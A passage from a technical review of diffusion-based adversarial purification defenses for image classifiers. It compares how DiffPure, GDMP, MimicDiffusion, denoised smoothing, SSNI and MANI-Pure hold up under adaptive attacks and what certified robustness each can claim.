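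Kassis and colleagues also objected to judging an attack by a single purification, because the result depends on one random draw. They tried two alternatives that purify each picture ten times. One counts the attack as successful if any of the ten gets the wrong label, and the other takes a majority vote. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured on 256 pictures with a larger network.

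| Gradient | All ten must be right | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% |
| Exact, through the whole purifier | 17.2% | 39.5% |

The table separates the two causes of inflated robustness. Using the exact gradient lowers accuracy by 33 percentage points when the defense still decides by majority vote. Requiring ten correct answers instead of a majority, still with the exact gradient, lowers it by another 22. Most of those 22 points come from images that the defense still labels correctly more than half the time, so a majority vote can protect them.

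The stricter figure of 17.2% also overstates what an attacker achieves with ten tries. The test repeats the ten purifications at every attack step, so over 100 steps a picture may have to be classified correctly after each of 1,000 purifications. Because of the nag factor from the previous section, a picture that gets the right label on 99.9% of draws throughout would pass only 37% of the time.

The vote cannot explain the rest of the loss. It labelled 91.0% of clean pictures correctly, so the attack made the majority vote wrong for about half of all pictures. A vote of ten can go wrong by chance when the result is close, and Kassis and colleagues found that larger votes helped somewhat. But a larger vote cannot correct the result for a picture that usually gets the wrong label. Lee and Kim also found that combining up to 40 purifications improved accuracy on clean pictures but left accuracy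 under attack about the same.

Kassis and colleagues attribute the failure to the attack steering the denoiser towards adversarial outputs. Their theorem describes this as a change in the denoiser's parameters, though the attack changes only the denoiser's input, not its stored weights. Still, the denoiser cannot be treated as a fixed projection onto natural images when the attacker can differentiate through it. The fixed-seed experiment by Lucas and colleagues suggested that most of DiffPure's robustness came from this denoising step.

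Another attack in *DiffBreak* replaces the limit on how much each pixel can change with a limit on perceptual distance, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. It makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. It lowered DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10, even against votes of 128 purifications, and to zero on ImageNet, where the votes were smaller.

DiffPure's Gaussian noise is equally strong at every spatial frequency, so it hides two changes of the same 2-norm equally well. Kassis and colleagues' argument that noise masks smooth changes less well than changes to individual pixels is therefore not quite right for DiffPure. A smooth change may succeed because it can have a larger 2-norm before people notice it, or because the denoiser treats it as part of the picture. Calibrating noise to 8/255 gives no guarantee against such a change.

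### When the input bypasses the noise

Some purifiers also use the original input to guide the denoising. GDMP, a 2022 defense, pushes the picture back towards the input after each step to preserve the input's content. This acts like a skip connection around the noise layer, so the post-processing argument no longer applies.

Lee and Kim tested GDMP with no guidance and with two measures of similarity to the input. The attack budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

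| Guidance | Clean pictures | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Guidance improved accuracy on clean images and made almost no difference under BPDA, but it removed most of the protection under the stronger attack. This is some of the clearest evidence for the argument in the purification literature, because guidance changes only the path that bypasses the noise and leaves the base defense the same.

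MimicDiffusion goes further by generating a new picture from pure noise and using the input only as guidance. Its designers reported accuracy above 92% under adaptive attack. Kassis and colleagues found that the original evaluation had failed to compute the gradient through the guidance, which requires second derivatives that standard software leaves out by default. With those derivatives included, accuracy fell to between 26% and 28% by majority vote, and to below 5% when all 128 purifications had to be classified correctly. The starting noise never covers the attacker's change, even though starting from pure noise sounds like the strongest possible randomisation.

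### Denoised smoothing

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, use the same ingredients to obtain certificates. They begin with the noise level σ and look up the diffusion time at which

(1 − α)/α = σ²

with σ measured on the model's own pixel scale. They add the noise, denoise the picture, classify it, and repeat this 100,000 times for each CIFAR-10 picture. The certificate of Cohen and colleagues then applies to the vote.

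Carlini and colleagues run their denoiser once per draw to estimate the clean picture directly, which is much faster than taking many small steps and also gave higher accuracy. They suggest that a long denoising process adds new noise and then generates new details, which can destroy information about the original picture. At the speed they report, 100,000 draws for one CIFAR-10 picture take about two minutes, whereas a hundred denoising steps per draw would take hours.

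With noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the best level chosen for each radius, they certified the following shares of pictures without retraining either model:

| Dataset | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.0% | 32.1% | not reported |
| ImageNet | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |

For comparison, they list PixelDP at 2% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on ImageNet at radius 0.5.

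DiffPure could have a certificate of this kind. With a vote of 100,000 draws at its usual noise level, the largest possible radius would be about 0.65, which covers a change of 3/255 at every value. The two methods therefore differ less in their denoisers than in the robustness claimed for them. Nie and colleagues claimed robustness at a budget where the noise could not guarantee it, so their claim depended on the strength of the attack used to test it. Carlini and colleagues claim only what can be proved from the vote, which does not reach 8/255 for most CIFAR-10 pictures.

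A weak denoiser also affects the two defenses differently. In denoised smoothing, its mistakes on noisy clean pictures lower the winning label's share of the vote, which shrinks or removes the certificate but does not make it false. Hedayatnia and colleagues trace much of the remaining loss to such mistakes. In DiffPure, a mistake that appears only on attacked pictures goes undetected until someone finds the attack.

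Kassis and colleagues object that certificates need thousands of random draws per image and cover only small 2-norm changes, while people may overlook much larger ones. Both points are true, and their smooth attack illustrates the second. A certificate may therefore cover too little or need too much computation for a given use, but this does not make an uncertified vote safer.

### Noise that varies with the picture

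Two 2025 proposals try to use less noise where it does the most harm. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a picture of a dog that is labelled "frog" after purification with t\* = 0.1 but labelled correctly with t\* = 0.06. Its method, SSNI, therefore chooses t\* separately for each input.

SSNI chooses how much noise to add using the score, the direction in which a small change would make the picture more probable under the diffusion model. A long score vector suggests that the picture is far from ordinary clean pictures, so SSNI adds more noise. Sun and colleagues found that the vector's length grows with the size of a PGD attack. They report that adding SSNI to several existing purifiers, including DiffPure, improves both clean accuracy and accuracy under an adaptive white-box attack.

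The noise therefore depends on how suspicious the input looks, which the attacker can influence, rather than on the attack budget. An attacker who finds a harmful change with a short score vector faces less noise. If t\* drops from 0.1 to 0.06, the equivalent σ drops from 0.17 to 0.10, and the ratio for an 8/255 attack rises from 10 to 17. The usual smoothing certificate does not apply, because changing the image also changes the noise level. A convincing test would need an attack that both shortens the score vector and fools the classifier.

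In *MANI-Pure*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) vary the noise within each picture. They found that common attacks mostly change high spatial frequencies, the fine detail, where natural pictures have little energy. MANI-Pure measures the energy in each frequency band of the input and gives weak bands large weights. It converts the weights into a map with one value per pixel and multiplies Gaussian noise by this map.

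As written, this formula does not concentrate the noise at high frequencies. If two neighbouring pixels have independent noise with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the sum of their noise, which represents smooth change, and the difference, which represents fine detail, both have a variance of 5. Likewise, multiplying independent noise by a map across a whole picture changes how much noise each place receives, but every frequency still receives the same amount on average.

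MANI-Pure's denoising stage also copies the strengths of the input's low-frequency components into the image at every step, on the grounds that attacks leave them mostly intact. Like guidance in GDMP, this lets information from the input bypass the noise, which smooth attacks like the one in *DiffBreak* could exploit. Because the noise map also depends on the input, neither the post-processing argument nor the usual certificate applies.

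On 512 CIFAR-10 pictures, MANI-Pure's reported accuracy was 91.0% under PGD with EOT at 8/255, compared with 94.1% on clean pictures. But in the same experiment DiffPure kept 85.6%, only one percentage point below its clean accuracy, whereas Lee and Kim had reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.8%. Huang and colleagues used a different classifier, CLIP, but it was not the source of the robustness, because it kept only 2.2% accuracy under PGD without a defense.

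Their PGD attack used 10 steps and 10 draws per step, which is one fortieth of the gradients that Lee and Kim used. The small number of steps may not be the main problem, since Kassis and colleagues reached 48.1% with 10 steps and corrected gradients. BPDA also lowered MANI-Pure's accuracy more than PGD did, to 88.7%, although attacks using direct gradients were far stronger than BPDA in both re-evaluations of DiffPure. Their attack barely affects DiffPure, so it cannot show that MANI-Pure improves on DiffPure.
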